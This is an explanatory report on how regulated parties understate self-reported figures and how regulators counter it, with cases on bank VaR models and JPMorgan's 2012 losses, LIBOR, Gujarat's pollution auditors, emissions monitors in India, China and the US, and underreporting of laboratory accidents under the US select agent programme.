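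Banks can get these results without falsifying anything. For *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova read the public reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 and recorded how each calculated its VaR. Banks that used Monte Carlo simulation reported about 10% more risk than similar banks that used other methods. Reported VaR was 13% higher when banks scaled up a one-day figure than when they calculated a 10-day figure directly, and 50% higher when they used more than the required minimum of historical data.

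Regulators allowed all of these options, so this is favourable method choice. Banks with little equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside turbulent periods, the choices that lowered reported risk did not cause frequent exceptions, so the back-test gave banks little reason to avoid them. The latest version of the study, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), finds that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting less of it, so their lower figures did not reflect safer portfolios.

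### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, breached its own risk limit and then changed the model it used to calculate risk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs these events from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and messages.

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The portfolio grew from a net $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

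JPMorgan used VaR for internal limits as well as for capital requirements. The limit was $95 million for the Chief Investment Office and $125 million for the whole bank. Both limits applied to one-day VaR at the 95% level, which losses should have exceeded on about one day in 20.

On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed VaR above both limits. The bank stayed over its own limit for four days, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, received the notices. Selling positions would have lowered VaR, but the unit's risk managers told their superiors that a new model would soon reduce it. On 23 January Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The bank approved the new model a week later. The unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the traders kept buying.

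The new model's designer had a reasonable argument for it. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR on a single day in the previous year. With an accurate 95% model, the chance of this over 250 days is 0.95^250, or about 3 in a million, so the old model probably overstated losses on ordinary days. But results from a quiet year were not evidence of how risky the portfolio would be after the traders tripled it.

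The evidence about motive is also strong. In December 2011 the head of the trading operation had sent a plan to cut the unit's risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total from which regulators calculate required capital, by $13 billion, more than half of it by changing models. The new model's designer worked with the traders, had never built a VaR model before, and felt rushed. The bank later discovered that the model required staff to enter data by hand and contained calculation errors, and it returned to the old model on 10 May 2012. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

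A team outside the trading unit had produced a much better warning by calculating a different measure, the potential loss over a year in very bad conditions. Its estimate for the positions held on 22 February was $6.3 billion. The trading unit's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The estimate was right about the scale of the final loss, though it came so close partly by luck. The designer of the VaR model then suggested dividing the positions between two capital calculations in whatever way gave the lowest total, and a colleague advised against putting such things in an email.

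The portfolio's reported losses were unreliable too. Credit derivatives have no single market price, only a range between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. The traders had normally valued theirs near the middle of the range, but as losses grew they moved towards the end that made the losses look smaller. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, whereas midpoint prices would have given $593 million. A back-test that compares a bank's risk estimate with its own loss estimate may therefore miss exceptions.

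The firms on the other side of the trades noticed the valuations because the collateral they were owed depended on them. Their disputes with JPMorgan reached $690 million. In May the bank told the unit to use the same values as its investment bank, which relied on an independent pricing service.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had most of the warning signs. From January to April, the unit breached its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times. JPMorgan should have obtained the agency's approval for the new model and did not, but it sent the agency routine reports of the breached limits and a notice that the model would greatly reduce the unit's VaR. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that the agency had asked any questions about the reports or the notice at the time.

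The Subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk. It would also have helped if JPMorgan had followed its usual practice of running the old and new models side by side for several months and examining the differences. The same precaution would suit any trigger whose indicator depends on a method that the regulated party can change.

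### How much the penalties cost

A higher multiplier is a weak penalty because it applies to the understated figure. If a bank understates its VaR by a share s, its required capital is k × (1 − s) × true VaR, where k is the multiplier. An honest bank in the green zone needs 3 × true VaR. A bank that understates by 20% needs as much capital as the honest bank only when k reaches 3.75, which takes eight exceptions. If it understates by more than 25%, it needs less capital even at the maximum multiplier of 4. The penalty also doesn't recover what the bank saved before the exceptions occurred. An effective deterrent has to come from closer supervision and the threat of losing permission to use the model.

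In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2021) collected data on the penalties that 19 large banks faced from 2002 to 2016. The back-test added an average of 0.09 to the multiplier, which raised required capital by at least $13 million for a bank with the average 10-day VaR of $152 million. Seven of the banks never faced a higher multiplier.

The penalties should at least encourage banks to improve poor models. The banks reported 98 model revisions, of which 53 lowered their capital requirements and 30 raised them. In one of Sizova's estimates, an extra exception in the past year raised the chance of a revision in a given quarter by 6 percentage points and the chance of a stricter model by 3. Another method gave much smaller effects. Quarters with a new model had 2.8 times as many exceptions as other quarters, and the result was about the same when the new model was meant to be stricter.

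In 2013 the United States introduced tougher rules on how banks measure and disclose trading risk. American banks then reported about 43% less risk relative to the other banks in the sample and had about 2.5 times as many exceptions. Sizova concludes that the penalties are too weak to make banks report truthfully.

That conclusion is probably right about periods of stress, but the evidence is limited. Banks may replace their models because their markets have become harder to predict, and the 2013 comparison includes only eight American banks, which also faced new trading restrictions around that time. Banks had very few exceptions in calm years, which suggests that something was making them cautious. Begley and colleagues think the wish to stay out of the yellow zone may be part of the explanation.

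*Banks Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022), a later draft, warns that recent rule changes may make disclosure even less truthful. The 2021 version objected that the new rules halve the penalties. The additions to the multiplier did fall by half, but so did the base multiplier. Five exceptions raise required capital by about 13% under both the old and the new rules, so the penalty is proportionally unchanged.

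### Limiting what a low estimate can save

The main reform since the financial crisis reduces what a bank can gain from a low estimate rather than raising the penalty for one. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor", which stops a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the amount a standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion, and it would gain nothing by lowering its estimate to $50 billion. But if the true value is $90 billion, the bank can still gain by understating it.

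Regulators have also restricted the models. The 2017 package replaced the approaches to operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems) with one standard formula. Banks may still model their trading risk, but the capital requirement now uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, so it reflects the size of extreme losses. The back-test still uses VaR.

Countries are adopting these changes slowly. The European Union is phasing in the floor, which started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030. It has delayed its new rules for trading risk until 2027. Britain also plans to start in 2027. In the United States, the Federal Reserve proposed in 2023 that large banks stop using their own models for credit and operational risk, but it never adopted that version of the rules.

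The case against floors and standard formulas is that they discard information. Mariathasan and colleagues note that a bank's own model can capture its particular risks better than an outside assessment. A formula may treat two loans as equally risky when the bank knows that one is much safer. Once the floor applies, the bank can replace the safer loan with the riskier one, which usually pays more interest, without increasing its capital requirement. Heavier monitoring can also lead banks to produce less information.

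This objection is strongest for well-capitalised banks. Plosser and Santos's findings suggest that weak banks' estimates contain less information, so less is lost when a floor overrides them. Banks' models have also become more alike, which makes them less useful for detecting the risks of a particular bank and exposes the whole system to the same errors. Mariathasan and colleagues would keep the internal models but have regulators require methods that reliably give conservative and precise estimates. That would preserve much of the information and leave banks less room to choose methods that favour them.

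Regulators went further with LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, and abandoned self-reporting. LIBOR was an average of the interest rates at which a panel of large banks said they could borrow from one another. Loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars used it. From 2012 onwards, regulators fined Barclays, UBS and other banks for submitting false rates to benefit their own traders or to look healthier during the financial crisis. On many days a bank had not taken out such a loan, so there was nothing to check its answer against.

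The main replacement for dollar LIBOR, whose panel stopped submitting rates in June 2023, is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from actual overnight loans backed by American government bonds. To move the new rate, a bank has to make real trades at bad prices in a very large market. But because these loans are secured, the rate doesn't show what banks pay to borrow without collateral, which LIBOR was meant to measure. The method also needs many transactions, so it can't measure a bank's possible future losses, for which no transactions exist.

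## Factory emissions measured by paid auditors and by automatic instruments

Engineers can measure a factory's emissions of particulate matter by collecting smoke from its chimney and weighing the soot and dust in it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire outside auditors to take these measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. When other engineers repeated the measurements, they found 59% over the limit.

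These figures come from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year field experiment run with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors at about half of 473 plants.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

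The Gujarat High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were not controlling pollution. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator.

The system had many of the safeguards that people propose for audits. Each four-person team needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports and cut off water and electricity to plants that filed no report.

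The plants chose and paid their auditors, and reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, about $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and most of the plants were in textiles, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The invented readings bunched below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat measurements found only 19% in that range. This rules out the explanation that plants were controlling their emissions just well enough to comply. The auditors' reports were wrong about good performers as well as bad ones. They showed fewer very clean plants than the repeat measurements found, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under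 the limit than to document a very low one.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers included all the eligible plants they could identify around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system and left 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, a plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random, so it could no longer look for a lenient one or dismiss one who reported a violation.

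A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they found. The fee covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit. The researchers had raised the money for the study, so the experiment did not settle who should fund such a pool permanently.

Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of never being checked.

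In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The researchers took the difference between each audit reading and its back-check and divided it by the standard deviation of the back-checks for that pollutant, so they could combine pollutants. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two averages. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

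Averaging makes sense because a plant's pollution changes from week to week, so even an honest auditor's reading may differ from the back-check. But if the differences keep their plus and minus signs, as they appear to in the published formula, an auditor who reports one pollutant too low can offset the error by reporting another too high.

### More accurate reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges run back-checks at plants in both groups. Under the old system, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the back-checks, across all pollutants. The new system cut this gap to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

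Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the same firms responding to different incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at comparison plants. The difference was 0.30 for water pollutants and too small to distinguish from chance for air pollutants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants contributed to the overall difference. It shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

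The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most reason to cut emissions, because an accurate report could lead the regulator to shut them down, while it made little difference to a plant slightly over the limit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to disconnect the power, compared with more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

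Under either system, around 30% of plants avoided the audit in a given year and submitted no report. The evidence suggests that especially dirty plants were among them. Better auditors can't help with plants they don't audit, so regulators need to enforce the duty to submit a report separately.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Gujarat's government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

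### Which part worked

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, fixed pay and back-checks each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all three. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no such jump in the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but nobody randomised its timing, so something else that changed at the new year could have contributed.

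The evidence on back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began checking plants in the comparison group, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked there started to report more accurately at other plants in the group, probably because they realised that someone could check those readings too.

The parts also seem to depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor get work, even if checks occasionally expose it. An auditor assigned at random but paid only 24,000 rupees can't afford to take the samples. A government that adopted only the cheapest part would therefore have little reason to expect the same results.

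The test also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. This conflict of interest also matters for outside audits of AI developers.

### More inspections

The same researchers ran another experiment alongside the audits, in which the regulator doubled the rate of inspections at plants chosen at random rather than by officials. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that these plants complied only slightly more often.

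The researchers' explanation for the weak effect of random inspections changed. An early report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), noted that the regulator had cited the inspected plants for more violations, and attributed the weak effect to sanctions still being several steps away. In the 2018 paper, the researchers instead emphasise targeting. The regulator inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but visited those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the regulator often already knew about the worst polluters, so the random visits found few new ones. Using a model in the 2018 paper, the researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the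 same number of random ones.

The two explanations are compatible. The regulator mainly punished extreme violations, so it did little about the moderate ones that random visits mostly found. Random back-checks could work in the audit experiment because they targeted auditors, who risked losing pay or future work over ordinary inaccuracies.

### Continuous monitors without penalties

A trial in Surat more directly tests whether better measurement helps when the regulator can't punish anyone for the results. It used continuous emissions monitoring systems, instruments that sit in a chimney and send readings to the regulator throughout the day. Sudarshan (2023), in *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India*, describes how the researchers randomly divided plants into groups that had to install the instruments at different times, so that they could compare plants that already had them with plants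 still waiting.

Indian law did not allow the regulator to penalise a plant based on these readings, so it used them to decide which plants to contact. Each week it sent a text message to the five plants with the worst emissions. If a plant stayed among the worst five, the regulator sent a formal letter after two weeks, held a meeting after three, and visited after four to take a sample by hand. Only a bad hand-collected sample could lead to legal action. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, describe a parallel series of steps for plants that failed to send enough data.

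Average particulate concentrations fell from 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre over the project, but they fell about as much at the plants without the early monitor requirement, so the overall drop can't be attributed to the monitors. The estimated effect of the monitors was a reduction of 19 milligrams per cubic metre, with a standard error of 29.

The monitors may still have had an effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 75 milligrams to an increase of about 37. Greenstone and colleagues add that plants in the comparison group were also installing monitors, which may have changed their behaviour even though they weren't yet sending data to the regulator. Still, the trial shows that a regulator shouldn't count on a large fall in pollution just because it receives better data.

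### A market with fines

In 2019 the regulator began using the readings in a market in Surat, where plants needed a permit for every kilogram of particulates they emitted. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 318 plants, all of which had to install monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left the rest under the old rules.

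After each four-to-six-week period, the regulator compared a plant's permits with its recorded emissions and fined it for any shortfall. An earlier draft, *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2023), reports that two plants fell short in the first period. The regulator charged them twice the maximum permit price for each excess unit, and compliance afterwards was almost perfect.

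Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside it. Both groups had monitors, so measurement alone can't explain the difference. Enforcement can't fully explain it either, because the market also let plants trade permits and its cap proved stricter than the old rules. Gujarat has since brought all the original plants into the market and opened a second market in Ahmedabad, according to The Week's *India's first pollution market cuts emissions* (2025).

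The estimate is a range partly because monitors sometimes stopped sending data, and the result depends on what the researchers assumed about emissions during those gaps.

### How a continuous monitor can mislead

An automatic instrument still depends on people. The monitors in Surat measured particles indirectly, for example through the electric charge that particles create as they pass a probe. To convert this signal into a concentration, engineers took about nine samples by hand while the boiler ran at different loads, then fitted a straight line:

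concentration = a + b × signal

If the laboratory understates every hand-collected sample by one-third, a and b will also be one-third too low, and so will every monitor reading until the next recalibration. A plant owner who wants low readings therefore only needs one day's calibration work to be falsified, and the people doing that work may have the same incentives as Gujarat's old auditors.

Sudarshan lists warning signs in the data, including long runs of zeros, flat lines and sudden drops in pollution. The team responded with automatic checks, encrypted transmission, surprise visits after calibration, and a rule separating the people who collected samples from the laboratory that tested them. The monitors sent data more reliably after the regulator announced what it would do about missing data, and again after the market opened. Regulators may therefore be wrong to wait for perfect instruments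 before making rules, because the rules give plants a reason to maintain the instruments.

The monitors also revealed a weakness in sampling by hand. At one plant, emissions dropped while officials took a sample and rose again afterwards. This was the same kind of test recognition as Volkswagen's, except that the plant's staff, rather than software, probably recognised the test.

### Automated stations in China

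Chinese cities used to report the readings from their own air monitoring stations, and the central government used those readings to judge the cities' leaders. Starting in 2012, the central government introduced automatic stations that sent their readings directly to a national centre instead of through local officials.

Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu studied the switch to automatic monitoring in a 2022 paper, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*. Stations switched on different dates, and the researchers made 654 comparisons, each looking for a sudden break in a station's readings on the date it switched. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. Real pollution was unlikely to have jumped in so many places on the day their stations switched, and satellite readings showed no matching jump.

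If the new figures were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low, since 1 ÷ 1.35 is 0.74. The understatement was larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Some of it may have come from poor equipment or careless work. But the bunching tests on Chinese data could have missed an understatement this large, because they detect only manipulation close to the "blue-sky" cutoff and not a general lowering of the readings.

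Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automatic monitoring began, which suggests that people had been buying too little protection because the earlier, false figures understated how bad the air was.

Automation makes it harder to change a reading, but people can still tamper with the air that enters the instrument. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the intakes of monitoring equipment, and a court later convicted them. Automated stations therefore need locks, cameras and comparisons with neighbouring stations.

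### Pollution on the days between measurements

Some American air monitors run only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou estimated from satellite data that pollution near these monitors was 1% to 2% lower on scheduled days than on other days.

Weather and weekends can't easily explain the gap, because weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle and the schedule rotates through the days of the week. The gap was larger at times of high pollution, when an area was at greater risk of violating the federal standard. Cities also issued more public pollution warnings on scheduled days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions.

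A gap of this size matters mainly in areas very close to the standard. Measuring every day would solve the problem. Keeping the measurement dates secret would also help and cost less. Gujarat's auditors similarly did not know which of their readings the colleges would check.

### American power plants and missing data

The United States has used continuous monitors on power plants since the 1990s, when it created a market to reduce acid rain. Large coal plants need an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. One monitor in the chimney measures the concentration of the gas, another measures how fast the exhaust flows, and the two together give the mass emitted each hour.

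The plant owns and operates the monitors, so their readings are self-reported, but EPA rules specify how it must test them. Every day the plant feeds gas of a known concentration into the instrument and compares the reading with the true value. Every quarter it repeats the check at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers bring separate equipment and take at least nine measurements alongside the plant's own. If the plant's monitor reads systematically low, the plant must multiply its later readings by a correction factor, but it can't adjust them downward if the monitor reads high.

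These tests are harder to corrupt than the calibrations in Surat because certified cylinders of sulphur dioxide are available, while no equivalent standard is sold for soot. The plant sends its hourly data to the EPA electronically every quarter. The agency checks the data with software and publishes them, so competitors, researchers and environmental groups can look for irregularities.

When a monitor breaks or fails a test, its readings don't count until it passes one. The plant must fill the gap with values set by a formula, and these become less favourable to the plant as the monitor becomes less reliable. The main rules for sulphur dioxide are as follows.

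| Share of operating hours with valid data over the past year | Value used for missing hours |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | Gaps up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after. Longer gaps: that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Gaps up to 8 hours: the same average. Longer gaps: that average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
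| 80% to 90% | The highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | The maximum the plant could potentially emit |

An invented example shows how this affects incentives. Suppose a plant has a scrubber, which removes most of the sulphur dioxide from its exhaust, and normally emits 1 ton an hour. In the last 720 valid hours, its emissions were above 1.4 tons in a tenth of the hours and never above 2 tons. An allowance costs $500 per ton. The real rules fill in concentration and flow separately, but a single hourly figure is enough here. The plant's gain from a gap in the data is

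gain = price × missing hours × (true emissions − substituted emissions)

If the rule treated missing hours as zero, breaking the monitor for 100 hours would save the plant 500 × 100 × (1 − 0), or $50,000. Under the actual rule, a plant with an otherwise reliable monitor must report 1.4 tons for each missing hour, so the same gap costs it 500 × 100 × (1.4 − 1), or $20,000. If repeated failures bring its valid data below 90%, it must report 2 tons for each missing hour, and the next 100-hour gap costs it $50,000.

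The plant could still gain by switching off the scrubber while the monitor is broken. If it then emits 10 tons an hour and reports 1.4, over 100 hours it avoids paying for 860 tons, worth $430,000. The EPA closed this loophole by requiring plants with such equipment to keep records showing that it was working properly during the gap. Without these records, the plant must report its maximum potential emissions. If that is 12 tons an hour, the 100 hours cost it $600,000 in allowances, more than the $500,000 it would have paid for its true emissions.

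The rule is hard on plants whose monitors fail by accident, but it gives them a reason to repair the monitors quickly and keep spare parts. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a monitor on purpose. A plant can still hide a brief peak inside a short gap, because the formula fills short gaps using the hours on either side. The rule depends on a credible figure for maximum emissions, which engineers can calculate for a power plant from the sulphur in its coal and the amount of coal it can burn.

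## Laboratory accidents that only the laboratory can report

When a power plant's monitor fails, the EPA can see that an hour of data is missing and fill the gap with a figure unfavourable to the plant. But if a laboratory doesn't report an accident, its record looks the same as that of a laboratory that had none. Often only the people in the room know about a spill or a needlestick, and sometimes even they don't notice it. American rules on dangerous pathogens depend heavily on these people to report accidents.

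### What a laboratory must report

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The list includes Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and ricin. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run together. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered.

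These laboratories must report every theft, loss or release. A loss means the laboratory can't account for some of its material. A release covers any exposure of a worker or any escape beyond the first layer of containment, so a bite from an infected animal or a failed glove can count.

*Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), describes the reporting process. The laboratory must contact the programme within 24 hours, even if it isn't sure that anything happened, and must also tell the police about a theft or loss. Within seven days it sends a form with the details. Programme staff then decide whether the event was real and how dangerous it was, and may inspect the site. If they confirm the event, they write to the laboratory with the corrections they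 expect and keep the case open until the laboratory has made them.

A laboratory that fails to report can receive a warning letter or a corrective plan, lose its registration, or face a fine from the inspector general. Severe measures are rare. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one organisation for a possible fine over its inventory and records. The government also runs confidential lines for staff and outsiders to raise concerns, but these have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

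### Laboratories outside the duty

A laboratory's duty to report a release depends on the pathogen. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample must report a release even if it has never registered. A research laboratory that studies HIV, tuberculosis or typhoid has no such duty, because those pathogens aren't on the list. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted in *Biological Laboratories* (2010) that the select agent programme covers only a fraction of the country's biological laboratories.

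The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, also requires institutions it supports to report significant accidents and illnesses in research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material within 30 days, and some exposures immediately (NIH, 2026). A company that takes no NIH money and studies an unlisted natural pathogen falls outside both schemes, although general workplace rules may require it to record injuries.

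Two microbiologists died in 2000 after catching *Neisseria meningitidis*, an unlisted bacterium that causes meningitis, in their laboratories. Investigators then looked for earlier cases and found 14 that nobody had reported, eight of them fatal. GAO thinks the two deaths might have been prevented if laboratories had known about the earlier cases.

The select agent programme has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers since it began in 2003, partly because its regulations exempt some weakened strains. In 2009 a University of Chicago researcher died of plague after working with an exempt strain.

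### Counts that rise as reporting improves

Between February 2003 and December 2006, HHS and USDA received 83 reports of theft, loss or release, or about 21 a year. Their *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2022) lists eight losses, 193 releases and no thefts for 2018. In 2024 there were nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts.

The yearly total has grown about thirteenfold. The CDC attributes the growth it had seen by 2018 to greater awareness of the rules, and laboratories are unlikely to have become thirteen times as dangerous. Of the 273 release reports in 2024, 83 came from registered laboratories and 190 from unregistered ones. The unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. A hospital technician may handle a sample on an open bench before knowing what is in it.

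The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = accidents × share noticed × share of noticed accidents reported

Suppose one laboratory has four accidents in a year, notices them all and reports them all. Another has 20, notices 10 and reports two. A rule that triggered extra inspections after three reports would send inspectors to the safer laboratory and give it a reason to report less.

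Infections are harder to overlook than spills, but the share of reported releases that lead to infection still depends on which releases laboratories report. From 2004 to 2010 the programme received reports of 639 releases and linked 11 infections to them, a rate of 1.7%. With roughly 10,000 people approved to work with select agents, that was about 1.6 infections per 10,000 people a year. None of the 273 releases in 2024 led to an illness. At the earlier rate, that many releases would have led to between four and five infections on average, and the chance of none would have been about 1%. Safety may have improved, but laboratories may also have started to report milder incidents, which would lower the rate without preventing any infections.

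The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 201 of the 275 organisations registered with the CDC filed no report from 2013 to 2015. The CDC worried that some of these were underreporting and might be more dangerous than those that reported regularly.

### Texas A&M

Texas A&M University had this kind of clean record. In February 2006 one of its workers caught brucellosis while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*, a bacterium then on the list. Doctors diagnosed it that April. University staff knew about the infection but didn't tell the CDC. The university also didn't report blood tests suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, the select agent that causes Q fever.

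Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, brought the cases to light by requesting the university's records under the Texas public information law. The university reported the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, a year late, and the Q fever results became public in June. A request to the federal government would probably have failed, because the law that created the modern programme protects much of the government's information about individual laboratories from disclosure.

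The CDC suspended all the university's select agent research on 30 June 2007. Its inspectors then found more violations, including missing vials and people working with select agents without approval. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, the largest fine under the programme at that time.

Hammond succeeded because the university had kept written records. If nobody had tested the workers' blood, or if staff had discussed the infection only in person, there would have been no document to request. The programme received at least 640 reports in the four years from 2007 to 2010, compared with 83 over almost four years before that. The fine and the publicity may have contributed to the increase, but the programme was also explaining its rules more actively, and the figures can't show how much each contributed.

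### Accidents that the form left out

Laboratories often kill a pathogen before sending it to colleagues, so that the colleagues can study it safely. If this inactivation fails, the recipients handle live material without protection. GAO's 2016 report *High-Containment Laboratories* examined how often this happened from 2003 to 2015 and found that the total was unknown.

The programme knew of ten cases of failed inactivation. GAO found 11 more and couldn't tell how many both had missed. An important reason for the undercount was that the reporting form didn't ask laboratories to identify failed inactivations, so a laboratory could honestly report a release and the programme would later be unable to find it among the other reports. The programme added "inactivation failure" to the form in November 2017.

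A better form doesn't help when the laboratory doesn't know it has failed. Over 12 years, a Defense Department laboratory shipped live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories, believing it had killed the bacteria. The mistake came to light by accident in May 2015, after a commercial laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from a sample it had received. Routine tests of a random share of shipments by someone other than the sender would provide a deliberate check for such mistakes.

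### A regulator with laboratories of its own

The programme can't be a fully independent check, because both of its parent agencies run laboratories that it regulates. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) criticised this arrangement. The two agencies had agreed in March 2015 that CDC inspectors would lead the inspections of USDA laboratories, but USDA inspectors still led at least three of them later that year. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

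GAO had already found uneven enforcement. The programme referred failed inactivations at various laboratories for investigation, but did not refer two incidents in 2014 at laboratories belonging to HHS, the CDC's parent department. A conflict of interest could explain the difference, but so could inconsistency alone, since the programme had no written criteria for referrals until 2017.

The need for expertise is a weak reason to have agencies inspect themselves. Great Britain gives the job to an independent health and safety agency, whose inspectors can still ask outside experts for advice. There are other arguments for the present structure. Programme officials told GAO that being inside the two agencies lets inspectors respond quickly to an emergency, as well as consult scientists who know unfamiliar equipment. The inspectors also generally work in different divisions from the laboratories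 they inspect.

### How common underreporting is

Biosafety officers receive accident reports inside an institution, so they are well placed to judge how many accidents are never reported to them. In Manheim's *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, 63% of 60 officers, most of them probably in the United States, said that reports don't usually leave the institution. Outsiders therefore can't use those reports to count accidents. This isn't evidence of rule-breaking, since institutions have no duty to report many accidents to anyone outside.

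Of the 60 officers, 49 (82%) agreed that workers had reasons not to report. Of these, 29 mentioned loss of funding, 25 loss of a job, 25 the difficulty of reporting and 24 social pressure. The same share of officers, 82%, thought that workers understood why reporting mattered for their own safety. One officer guessed that far fewer than 5% of near misses reached the office, but perhaps more than 95% of those involving the most dangerous pathogens did.

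Manheim estimates that the response rate was low, at about 8.7%, based on 712 people with biosafety duties in an earlier survey of much the same group. Among respondents, 82% saw disincentives, but the true share would be about 7% if no nonrespondents saw them and about 98% if all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey doesn't show where the true share lies between them. It also measures officers' opinions about motives, not the number of missing reports.

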